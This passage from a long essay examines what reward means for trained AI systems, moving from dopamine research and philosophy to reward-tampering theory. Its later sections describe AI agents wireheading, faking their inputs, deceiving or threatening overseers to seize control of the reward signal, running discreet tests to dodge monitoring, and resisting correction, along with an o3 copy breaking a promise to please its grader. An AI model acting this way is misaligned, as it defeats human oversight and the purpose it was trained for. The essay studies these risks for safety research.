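Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported the opposite combination in 1991. When they stimulated rats' hypothalamus with electrodes of the kind Olds had used, the rats ate more, but their facial expressions showed no extra liking for the food.

Berridge and Robinson call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the enjoyment of it "liking". Wanting in this sense needs no plan or considered goal. On this reading, a rat at Olds's pedal badly wants the next pulse of current but may enjoy it very little. Pedal pressing and tongue movements are both behaviour, so neither proves that the rat feels pleasure, but tongue movements are the better guide.

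### When a full reward gives no error

Sutton's work on prediction supplied another account of dopamine, in which it signals surprise. A temporal-difference learner, the kind of algorithm that he developed, keeps a prediction V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When it moves to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

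The first two terms are the reward the learner has just received and the reward it now expects, discounted by γ. The last term is what it had predicted. The learner then adjusts V(s) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, after which nothing else happens. Suppose also that γ is 1 and each adjustment corrects half of the error. On the first trial V(tone) is 0, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises to 0.5. The error is 0.5 on the second trial and 0.25 on the third. Once V(tone) reaches 1, the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, although the monkey still gets the whole drop.

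The tone now produces the error. If it sounds at unpredictable moments, the monkey expects nothing just before it, so the error when it sounds is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, even though no juice has arrived. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in the journal Science that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead. When the juice failed to come, firing fell below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. Barto finds the match remarkable because researchers had developed the algorithms from a computational perspective. He writes that scientists now almost universally accept that dopamine bursts carry reward prediction errors. He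 adds that these might be temporal-difference errors.

If dopamine bursts were pleasure, the monkey would stop enjoying juice once it learned when to expect it. People keep enjoying their morning coffee even when it tastes exactly as they expected. Still, Robb Rutledge and colleagues found in 2014 that people's happiness during a gambling game depended more on recent expectations and prediction errors than on how much they had won so far. This links prediction errors to happiness but doesn't show that they are the same thing.

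| | What it is | Where it comes apart from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | What the learner receives, such as juice worth 1 | A fully expected drop is still worth 1 but gives an error of 0 |
| Prediction error | The gap between what the learner gets or newly expects and what it predicted | A surprising tone gives an error of 1 but no juice |
| Wanting | A pull towards something | Stimulated rats ate more without signs of liking the food more |
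| Felt pleasure | An enjoyable experience | Rats without dopamine seemed to enjoy sugar but didn't seek food |

A sentence such as "the model gets a dopamine hit from reward" runs all four together.

### The argument from pleasure to motive

People who expect trained systems to pursue reward sometimes rely, more or less openly, on this argument:

1. Reward is like pleasure.
2. Creatures pursue pleasure.
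3. So a system trained with reward will pursue reward.

Reward resembles pleasure in that behaviour leading to either tends to become more common. But creatures pursue pleasures that they can remember or imagine, and a trained policy may contain no memory or concept of reward. The cleaning robot's network receives images as input, but not the reward. It could acquire habits from reward, as Thorndike's cats did from satisfaction, without representing the reward that strengthened them.

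*Reward Function Design*, an essay on the design of brain-like AI, explains that even an agent that plans ahead, which looks more like a pleasure-seeker, generally judges its plans by its learned value function, not by the true reward. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. If the robot has never pressed the button on the shelf, its value function may give a poor estimate of the reward for pressing it.

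It's also doubtful that pleasure is all that creatures pursue. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted through electrodes attached to their brains. Most people refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually write a novel or raise a child, not just have the experience of having done so. Fear of change may explain some of these refusals. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, without telling them anything about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. The rest chose to leave, even though they weren't promised that reality would be more pleasant.

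A hedonist can reply that people refuse the experience machine because the thought of it repels them, so they are still avoiding something unpleasant. This reply is hard to refute, but it changes what "pursue" means. People now pursue pleasure in the sense that they choose whatever appeals to them most when they think about it, and past experience has shaped what appeals. Similarly, a trained system would choose whatever its past rewards had shaped it to favour, which might be clean floors rather than reward itself. In this sense, the claim that creatures pursue pleasure no longer implies that trained systems will seek reward.

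Humans show how loosely a reward function can constrain what a learner ends up wanting. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* treats innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain as the brain's reward function, and observes that people with these drives sometimes become compassionate and follow norms. How that happens is an open research problem.

The conclusion could still be true of some systems. The later copy of o3 was acting on a belief about reward, since whether it broke its promise depended on what it believed its grader wanted. An earlier copy, trained on the same invented documents, did this much less. That difference is hard to explain if, as the analogy with pleasure suggests, being trained with reward and knowing what earns it are enough to produce this behavior.

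### Can a signal also be a goal?

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in humans could correspond to reward. This counterpart has to supply the signals that update the mind, so it should be simple and innate, like the response to sugar. It also has to be of basic value to the agent, meaning what the agent is ultimately trying to get. He calls the difficulty of finding one thing that meets both requirements "the puzzle of reward".

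If reward is the innate signal, then science and love are roundabout ways to trigger responses to things like food and sex, and the ideal life is spent pressing a button that triggers the signal directly. Yet people regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem, and on reflection they can resist it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a famous conjecture, then we have to explain how they acquired those goals. Learning them would require a target to learn towards, but the goals were supposed to be that target.

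The solution in de Font-Reaulx's talk is to separate the reward signal from the agent's target. The brain uses light on the retina as evidence to estimate how far away an object is. In the same way, he proposes, the mind uses reward signals as evidence to estimate a hidden quantity of basic value. Other evidence can also change that estimate. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without a new reward signal. An agent like this has no reason to press its own reward button, because doing so would only produce misleading evidence, as an optical illusion does.

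This again treats pleasure as a lesson taught by the body. It fits how people talk about finding out what they value. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives the example of someone who thought they wanted something, tried it and found it "pretty meh".

The proposal also shares a weakness with the teaching framing. If reward signals are the agent's only evidence about basic value, the hypothesis that basic value is the signal fits the evidence as well as any other, and an agent that accepted it would press the button. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make the agent favour a different hypothesis from the start, as it would need to, since its standard form, as de Font-Reaulx acknowledges, uses the same number as both signal and target. Even without a button, if his learner's basic value is healthy eating but its signals respond to sugar, more experience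 won't correct its estimates.

The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats the reward signal as the agent's goal. He calls the reward function the agent's "North Star", which a designer or biology sets in advance and which learning can't revise. An agent rewarded for cheese, he argues, can't knowingly and competently choose grapes. That follows if the agent predicts reward accurately and makes no mistakes. But a real network trained to find cheese might head for anything yellow. Sripada could call that a mistake, but it is one only if the network's goal is cheese, which it may not be.

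### Does reward make a system better off?

If reward is pleasure, or even just what an agent seeks, training might be good or bad for the system. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) assumes a version of this by treating the reward function as the agent's self-interest, so that an action in a given state is good for the agent if the reward is positive, bad if it is negative and otherwise neutral. The paper uses that assumption to work out how terms such as "reason" and "fitting" might apply to an artificial agent. Showing that the agent has any interests would require a further argument.

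Brian Tomasik observes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that pleasure and pain teach animals what to seek and what to avoid by rewarding and punishing their behaviour. Reinforcement learning does much the same in a program, so he asks whether the program matters morally. In a 2014 paper he concluded that existing reinforcement learning agents do, to a very small but nonzero degree. This conclusion is easiest to accept if sentience comes in degrees, but he argued that even someone who thinks a mind is either conscious or not should give some probability to these programs having experiences that matter.

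Another argument is based on desire and doesn't depend on feeling. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that something is a desire because of its relation to reward and to the learning signals that reward produces. If so, machines could have desires, and on theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants, they could fare well or badly.

Both arguments apply even to very simple systems. A program of a few lines can compute the monkey's prediction errors, and Turing's five-state machine had a pleasure input. Tomasik can accept that such systems matter a tiny amount, but others will conclude that the arguments leave out whatever makes pleasure matter. The experiments on rats give a more specific reason for doubt, because they show that the dopamine system can fail while signs of enjoyment remain, even in an animal that very probably feels something. A learning signal in a machine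 is therefore weak evidence of enjoyment, particularly when the machine has nothing corresponding to the rat's separate reaction to sugar.

It's also unclear who would enjoy the reward, since the number goes to the training program and not to the policy. A chatbot with frozen weights usually receives no reward while it talks to people, so if receiving reward is what makes it better off, its welfare would end when training ends.

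The sign of the reward is another problem for the pleasure metaphor. Suppose the robot works for 100 steps and the trainer presses the button at ten of them, for a total reward of 10. If the programmer subtracts 1 from every reward, the total becomes −90. Every possible behaviour over those 100 steps loses the same 100, so the best behaviour stays the same. A training program that compares each total with the average total will also make the same updates. If positive reward is good for the robot and negative reward is bad, the subtraction has made a pleasant life unpleasant without changing anything the robot does or learns.

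Someone could instead locate welfare in prediction errors, which stay the same when rewards fall because accurate predictions fall with them. But once a learner predicts accurately, its errors average zero, so a well-trained system would gain no welfare overall from any amount of reward. Welfare would also depend on the learner's initial predictions. A monkey that began by expecting two drops of juice after the tone would have only negative errors as it learned to expect one, while a monkey that began by expecting none would have only positive errors from the same juice.

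The case for AI welfare doesn't have to rest on reward. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents built from language models have beliefs and desires because of how they store goals and plan with them. They say that on several leading theories of welfare, having beliefs and desires is enough for things to go well or badly for such an agent. The argument would apply equally to an agent trained without reward.

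## Reward as a drug

People who compare reward to a drug may be picturing either an addict or a planner. The addict tries the drug, gets hooked and ends up wanting it more than food. The planner has never touched the reward mechanism but works out that controlling it would yield more reward than doing the job. Both end up triggering the reward directly, and researchers call both of them wireheaders.

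A robot that behaves like an addict has to press its reward button before it can get hooked. Its developers can watch for a habit that grows with each press and persists even when pressing has downsides, and they can try to prevent the first few presses or keep them out of the training data. A robot that plans can pursue the button without ever having pressed it, as long as it has an accurate idea of where its reward comes from. It may clean perfectly until the day it can take the button safely, so its good behavior before then is weak evidence that it is safe. Moving the button to a higher shelf delays the problem, but a lasting remedy has to change what the robot counts as a good plan.

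### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist A. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, gave the addict an exact form. He started from temporal-difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its predictions until the reward prediction error reaches zero. Cocaine raises dopamine by chemical means. If dopamine carries the prediction error, Redish reasoned, then the drug produces an error even when the learner fully expected it. Leaving out his treatment of delays, the error becomes

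δ = max{ r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D }

Here D is the dopamine increase that the drug causes directly. The second term in the brackets keeps the error from dropping below D, however high the prediction V(s) rises.

Suppose one monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, and it corrects half of each error. Another monkey hears a tone before a drug that is also worth 1 but has a D of 0.025, the values Redish used in one of his simulations.

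| Times received | Value of the tone before juice | Value of the tone before the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 13.43 |

For the first few doses, the drug and the juice are hard to tell apart. After the sixth, the drug's error stays at 0.025, and every further dose adds 0.0125 to the value of the tone. By dose 166, the monkey values the drug above an ordinary reward worth 3. Without the floor on the error, the drug's value would level off at 1.025, slightly above that of the juice.

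The model makes predictions that don't follow from the simpler idea that drugs are very pleasurable. One is that users become less sensitive to price the longer they use. Redish contrasts this with economists' earlier theory of "rational addiction", in which users maximise their own utility but care more about the near future than the distant one. He argues that this theory makes drug use about as sensitive to price as other consumption. The model also predicts a different pattern of dopamine release. After training, juice produces a burst only at the cue, but cocaine should produce one at the cue and another when the drug arrives. Experimenters had already found this double signal in rats.

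A third prediction, that cocaine should prevent an effect called blocking, did worse. In blocking, animals that have learned that a tone predicts a reward learn little about a light that experimenters add later, because no error remains to drive the learning. On Redish's account, the error never goes away with cocaine, so animals should still learn about the light. When Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this on rats in 2007, the tone blocked learning about the light anyway.

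Human tests of the double signal have also been equivocal, according to *Disordered gambling*, a review of research on behavioural addiction. The review points out that the model gives drugs a unique power to addict, which is hard to reconcile with gambling addiction. Redish himself thought it "highly unlikely" that values grow without bound, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he reran his simulations with dopamine's effect shrinking by 1% at each dose, the values stayed finite and the behaviour looked much the same.

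So the model is at best a partial account of human addiction. Applied to machines, it shows that the drug metaphor assumes a fault in how the machine learns. A robot that presses its own button receives a reward of 1 per press, and an ordinary learner's estimate of what pressing is worth settles at a finite level, as it does for juice. The robot may still press all day if cleaning earns less reward, but its preference stops growing, and it would switch to an activity that offered more. The preference would keep growing only if the error itself were miscalculated, which guarding the button wouldn't prevent. This would happen if a training program subtracted the expected reward and then, through a bug, added a bonus for one particular action every time.

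### Goals as a number to maximise

The planner comes from theories about goals and has little to do with pharmacology. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and recommends moving away from it.

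In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing in "Reward is enough" that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. (The later paper on language models that see their own scores has the same title.) The 2021 paper's example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things are and persuade young children to make less mess.

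Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that such a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. He argues that designers would have to add constraints, and that the more a robot can do, the more constraints it needs. The robot he describes would be catastrophic, but it would still be removing mess. A robot that maximises the number it receives as reward could instead interfere with the person or sensor in the kitchen that produces that number.

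The reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express as reward, not what a trained network will pursue. Theorists of wireheading mostly left training out and asked what a perfect reward-maximiser would do.

Their standard model of a perfect agent is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and treats each as a theory of its environment. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward over all these theories. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that no computer could run AIXI, and that AIXI is defined as sitting outside its environment, exchanging only actions and observations with it.

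AIXI's reward comes from inside the environment, and AIXI can influence whatever produces it. *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an AIXI that receives reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. It could serve Bob's goals, but it could also deceive him, threaten him or get someone else to take his place. It can find these plans without first receiving reward from them, because it can predict their results.

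### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also writes a small program for the box, and this program can change what the agent observes next. A reward-maximising agent's observation includes its reward, so it can write a program that always outputs 1, the maximum.

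Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it would get from honest work in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most

p·r̄ + (1 − p)

even on the generous assumption that it earns a perfect reward in every world without a box. The box is therefore the better choice once

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If the reward is 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch to the box, but only the maximum reward rules it out.

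Ring and Orseau expected two other agents to use the box as well. A goal-seeking agent can make its observations show the goal being reached, and a prediction-seeking agent can feed itself inputs that are easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rats that pressed a bar for electric current. In both cases, an action raises the reward directly. However, the rats kept pressing after they had felt the current, while the idealised agent switches to the box because of a calculation.

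A wireheaded agent also differs from the popular picture of an addict in how it behaves afterwards. Ring and Orseau note that their reward-maximiser, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and take in information. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which put its supply of reward at risk. In a simplified case, the reward-maximiser's best behaviour became identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. People who expect a wireheaded machine to become inactive and harmless are relying on the comparison with a human addict.

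These results describe agents that nobody can build, and Ring and Orseau present most of the results as "arguments" rather than proofs. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn about the box.

### From a reward signal to a takeover

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) tried to extend the argument to agents that people might deploy. They wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

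"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a thought experiment in which designers have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly reporting how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well: reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which gives it a reason to control the camera and to stop anyone from interfering.

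In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out six premises. Each has drawn an objection or has an obvious one.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another and must work out each time what counts as success. Critics such as Alex Turner reply that an agent can understand perfectly well where reward comes from without wanting it.
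2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs. This isn't inevitable, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it unless designers take special care.
3. The agent doesn't find the camera hypothesis vastly less plausible than the box hypothesis. Cohen concedes that a chess program probably would, since it would need an elaborate theory about Earth and computers to suspect that reward came from anything except winning. One of his hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signalling to the agent that the number on it isn't the real reward. Cohen answered that the signal would have to reach the agent somehow, for instance through a button that the developers press. The agent could then learn that reward is whatever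 the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.
4. Testing is cheap. For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, it isn't. Nor is it cheap if the developers would switch the agent off for trying.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward. A host pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. He also wondered why the agent wouldn't simply change its own code. Cohen replied that people would shut down an agent that did only this, so it would need to secure its reward against people, and even against comets.
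6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible. Developers could post other AI systems as guards, but Cohen thinks that guards trained on reward would accept an offer of maximum reward for ever.

A numerical example shows how the second, third and fourth premises work together. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step and control of the camera would earn 1. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, and it would lose one unit of reward by testing it. Over N remaining steps, the expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.3 × N. That is 0.015 for an agent with five steps left, too little to justify losing one unit, but 3,000 for an agent with a million steps left.

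To deter that second agent, the probability would have to fall below about one in 300,000. If the agent weighted the two hypotheses as AIXI does, a program describing the camera hypothesis would need to be 19 bits longer than one describing the box hypothesis, a difference of less than three characters of ordinary text. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen writes that an agent with a long horizon would probably consider wireheading worth trying "just in case", even if it thought the intended explanation quite a bit more likely.

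But the calculation changes if someone might be watching. A 1% risk that the test gets the agent switched off lowers its expected reward by 0.01 × 0.7 × 1,000,000, or 7,000, which is more than twice the expected gain. Monitoring would then be enough to deter the agent, but only while it expected to get caught, and Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find a discreet experiment that sacrifices little reward.

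The argument is strong for an agent that chooses its actions by estimating long-run reward and revising its theory of where reward comes from. Whether it applies in practice depends on whether training produces such agents, which the first premise assumes. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents with short horizons, agents that avoid risk and agents that imitate people, but they have concerns about all of them. Short horizons, for instance, remove the incentive in the calculation above, but they also remove much of what makes a long-term planner useful.

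### Rocks, diamonds and two kinds of tampering

Designers who want to keep their planner need to know what it might tamper with. Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two types. An agent can change the reward function, meaning the program that turns information into a number, or it can feed that program false information.

An agent can change its reward function by corrupting the feedback that trains it. In one hypothetical case, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which keeps the reward always at maximum. An agent can also get reward from false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

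Both types appear in versions of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. In the version with adjustable settings, a visit to the user corrects the initial bias towards rocks. The table gives the reward per step in this version if the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, once the agent has finished moving things to the goal area.

| What the agent does | Final setting for rocks and for diamonds | Reward by the final settings | Reward by the starting settings |
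|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the settings alone and gathers both rocks | +1 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Visits the user and gathers the diamond | −1 and +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Switches diamonds to +1 and gathers everything | +1 and +1 | 3 | 1 |

An ordinary reward-maximiser chooses actions by the reward it will actually receive, which is shown in the third column. Tampering gives the most reward, and the behaviour that the designers wanted gives the least.

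In the second version of the grid, the reward function stays the same. The agent sees only four squares, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special square, as if taping a small picture to its camera lens. It fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

One remedy for the first type goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. The agent imagines where each plan would lead and scores the result with the reward function that it has now. At time k it maximises

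Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) in place of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θ stands for the settings. In the table, this means choosing by the last column. Tampering falls from 3 to 1 and loses its appeal.

However, this remedy for tampering gives the agent a reason to resist correction. Visiting the user now scores −1, so an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and gather rocks indefinitely.

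Everitt and colleagues avoid this with an agent that plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. Such an agent has no incentive to seek or avoid the correction. It passes the user as it works, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. It may also waste effort, because it can push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again.

Even this version may fail if other people or machines can read the reward function, because the agent might rewrite it to look like a trustworthy partner. The method also doesn't prevent the agent from faking its inputs, so Everitt and colleagues add another measure, which computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image. An agent that had taped four diamonds to its lens would still believe that the goal area was empty. But someone then has to build a reward function that interprets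 those beliefs correctly. The approach suits agents that score imagined futures with an explicit reward function, and a language model trained by policy gradient may have no such step for a designer to change.

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed changing the training instead, using a method called decoupled approval. Normally the robot takes an action and the trainer rates it. Under decoupled approval, the training program draws two actions independently from the policy. The robot carries out one, and the trainer rates the other as a proposal.

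Suppose the robot is equally likely to clean or to grab the button. The trainer rates cleaning at 1 and grabbing at 0, but whenever the robot grabs the button, every rating becomes 10. In normal training, grabbing is therefore rated 10 and cleaning 1, so the robot learns to grab. With decoupled approval, the robot grabs the button half the time whichever action it proposes. A proposal to clean therefore gets an average rating of (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5, and a proposal to grab gets (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. The false ratings raise both averages, but the update still favours cleaning.

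The drawback of this protection is that the trainer must judge an action before seeing its results, which is hard for the long and unfamiliar tasks that people most want to delegate. The protection also fails if the tampering is selective. For example, a hijacked button that gave a reward of 10 only to proposals to grab would teach the robot to grab.

### Stumbling on the reward

A case from the early 1980s fits neither the addict metaphor nor the planner metaphor. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and improving other rules. It scored each rule's worth and raised the score when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule's score soon rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat's team couldn't at first see why. They then found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list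 of discoverers.

The rule was tampering, since it falsified the record Eurisko used to calculate worth. But the rule had no model of Eurisko and no experience of reward. Eurisko had generated many rules and favoured those with high scores, so a rule that raised its own score was bound to do well once it appeared. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules could modify any safeguard he wrote in the same code. He eventually made a small part of the program impossible for the rules to modify.

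Isolation worked for Eurisko, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that it will keep working, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that both exposure and foresight affect how an agent pursues reward. He considers an agent that plans ahead, judges its plans by a learned value function and never stops learning. If the agent has learned to want a button on the wall pressed, it may seize the button. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind it, even if it understands the wiring, because its present values count against a plan that would wreck the thing it cares about and make it stop caring. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they know how it works.

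If the agent does short the wire once, the reward updates its value function, and it will want to do so again. Byrnes therefore calls wireheading an attractor, a condition that a system tends to stay in once it gets there. Cohen's agent treats an experiment with the wire as a way to learn what its goal really is while giving up little, whereas Byrnes's agent already has a goal and can see that the experiment would replace it.

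Small risks add up when the outcome is an attractor, a state the agent never leaves. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of shorting the wire, by accident or out of curiosity, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand days. Foresight can lower the daily risk, but it has to keep doing so for as long as the agent is learning.

One objection is that the agent's restraint depends on its valuing exactly the right step in the process that leads to reward. A less intelligent agent might be satisfied with a video of the button, and a slightly more intelligent one might decide that the wire was what mattered. Byrnes replies that a video brings no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in it, and that knowing about the wire doesn't by itself make the agent value it. Many people know what cocaine does and don't want it, which gives his view some support.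 But some of that resistance may come from evolution, and a machine would need another source for it.

Byrnes's argument applies much less to a chatbot whose weights stay fixed while people use it, because accidentally tampering with its reward once can't change its values. If an agent keeps learning after release, checking its goals beforehand isn't enough. Developers would also need to notice the first time it successfully tampers with its reward and discard the resulting update.

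## Reward as an update signal

Developers who discard an update after an agent tampers with its reward assume that reward affects the agent through updates. People who picture reward as only a signal start from the same assumption. They look at what the training program does with the reward value and set aside whether the system enjoys or craves anything. For policy-gradient algorithms, this calculation is short enough to follow in full.

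### The REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule that later algorithms still build on. Let π(a) be the probability that the robot takes action a in some situation, and r(a) the reward for it. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

To raise J, the training program needs to know how J responds to a small change in each weight w:

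∂J/∂w = Σ r(a) ∂π(a)/∂w

The program can't compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible action and the program only finds out the reward for the one the robot took. But the slope of ln π is the slope of π divided by π, so we can replace ∂π/∂w with π × ∂ln π/∂w:

∂J/∂w = Σ π(a) × r(a) ∂ln π(a)/∂w

Each term now has a weight of π(a), the probability that the robot takes action a. The sum is therefore an average over the robot's own behaviour, and a single attempt gives an unbiased estimate of it. The program can compute this estimate without the rewards that the other actions would have produced.

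Williams also subtracted a baseline b from the reward, such as a running average of past rewards. The average update stays the same as long as b doesn't depend on the action just taken, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the extra terms cancel. With a step size α, the rule is

Δw = α (r − b) ∂ln π(a)/∂w

Williams called his class of learning algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The last term, the eligibility, measures how much a small increase in a weight would have made the chosen action more likely. He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward.

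For longer tasks, he gave a single reward at the end of the episode and added up the eligibilities from every step. If the robot takes ten actions to bin a crisp packet, the same r − b multiplies the eligibilities of all ten, including any that were part of a pointless detour. The reward enters the calculation as a multiplier after the robot has acted, and the rule works the same way whether or not the robot knows that rewards exist.

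### Three things to do at the shelf

Suppose the robot is standing at the shelf with three options. Doing its task gives a reward of 1, idling gives 0, and seizing the button gives 10. The network assigns each option a number called a logit, and the option's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.

McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) derives the update for this case line by line. When the robot takes an action with probability p, the program changes that action's logit by α(r − b)(1 − p). It moves the logit of each other action in the opposite direction, by α(r − b) times that action's own probability. If we average over everything the robot might do and set α to 1, the baseline cancels and the expected change in an action's logit is

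p(r − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy.

| Starting probabilities | Change for the task | Change for idling | Change for seizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 50%, seizing one in a million, idling the rest | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.00001 |
| Task 50%, seizing 1%, idling 49% | +0.20 | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| Task 60%, seizing 10%, idling 30% | −0.36 | −0.48 | +0.84 |

In the first row, seizing earns ten times the reward of the task but gets an update about 26,000 times smaller. That update is an average. In a batch of 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that the robot never touches the button, in which case the reward of 10 doesn't affect the update at all. If the robot did hit the button once by accident, the update would raise the chance of a repeat from one in a million to about four in a million, assuming a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5.

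Learning the task can also make the robot less likely to seize the button. Suppose training continues from the first row without an accident until the robot does the task 99% of the time. The probability of seizing the button will have dropped to about one in five million, although seizing it would still earn the most reward.

This can happen even to actions that start out fairly common. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the best response starts with at least a one-in-six chance. The average reward rises throughout training, yet the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. The result holds even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

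Huang and colleagues were worried about losing good answers, so they keep resetting the reference point for the penalty to the most recent version of the model so that training can still find them. If the highest-reward response is to seize the reward button, the same method should help training find that response too.

In the second row, the robot seizes the button in 1% of attempts, or about a hundred times in a batch of 10,000, and training on each seizure makes it more likely to do so again. By the third row, the average reward has reached 1.6. The reward for the task has not changed, but it is now below average, so training pushes the robot away from the task.

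Under this formula, an action that the robot never tries gets no reinforcement, however much reward it would bring, while an action that it tries occasionally can become its usual behavior. But in real networks, actions share weights, so practice at reaching for cups on a shelf could make the robot more likely to reach for the button.

### What reward does not define

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), treated reward as an update signal in a 2022 essay arguing that trained systems do not, in general, try to maximise reward. He was writing about policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE.

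To make the claim testable, Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot would qualify if it preferred pressing its reward button in a dirty room to cleaning a room where nobody would press the button. Its network wouldn't need to represent reward explicitly.

Turner argued that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that a trained system wants reward. Williams described the learning system's objective as searching the space of possible weights for a point where expected reinforcement is highest. This search produces a set of weights, and we still have to find out what a system with those weights will do.

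Other researchers describe training in ways that blur the distinction between reward as an update signal and reward as the agent's goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says developers typically train modern agents through reward maximisation, which means optimising an AI to act so as to maximise the rewards it will receive in future. That is a fair account of which behaviour training favours. The paper also discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal other than the intended one, so it doesn't assume that a trained agent's goal is reward by definition.

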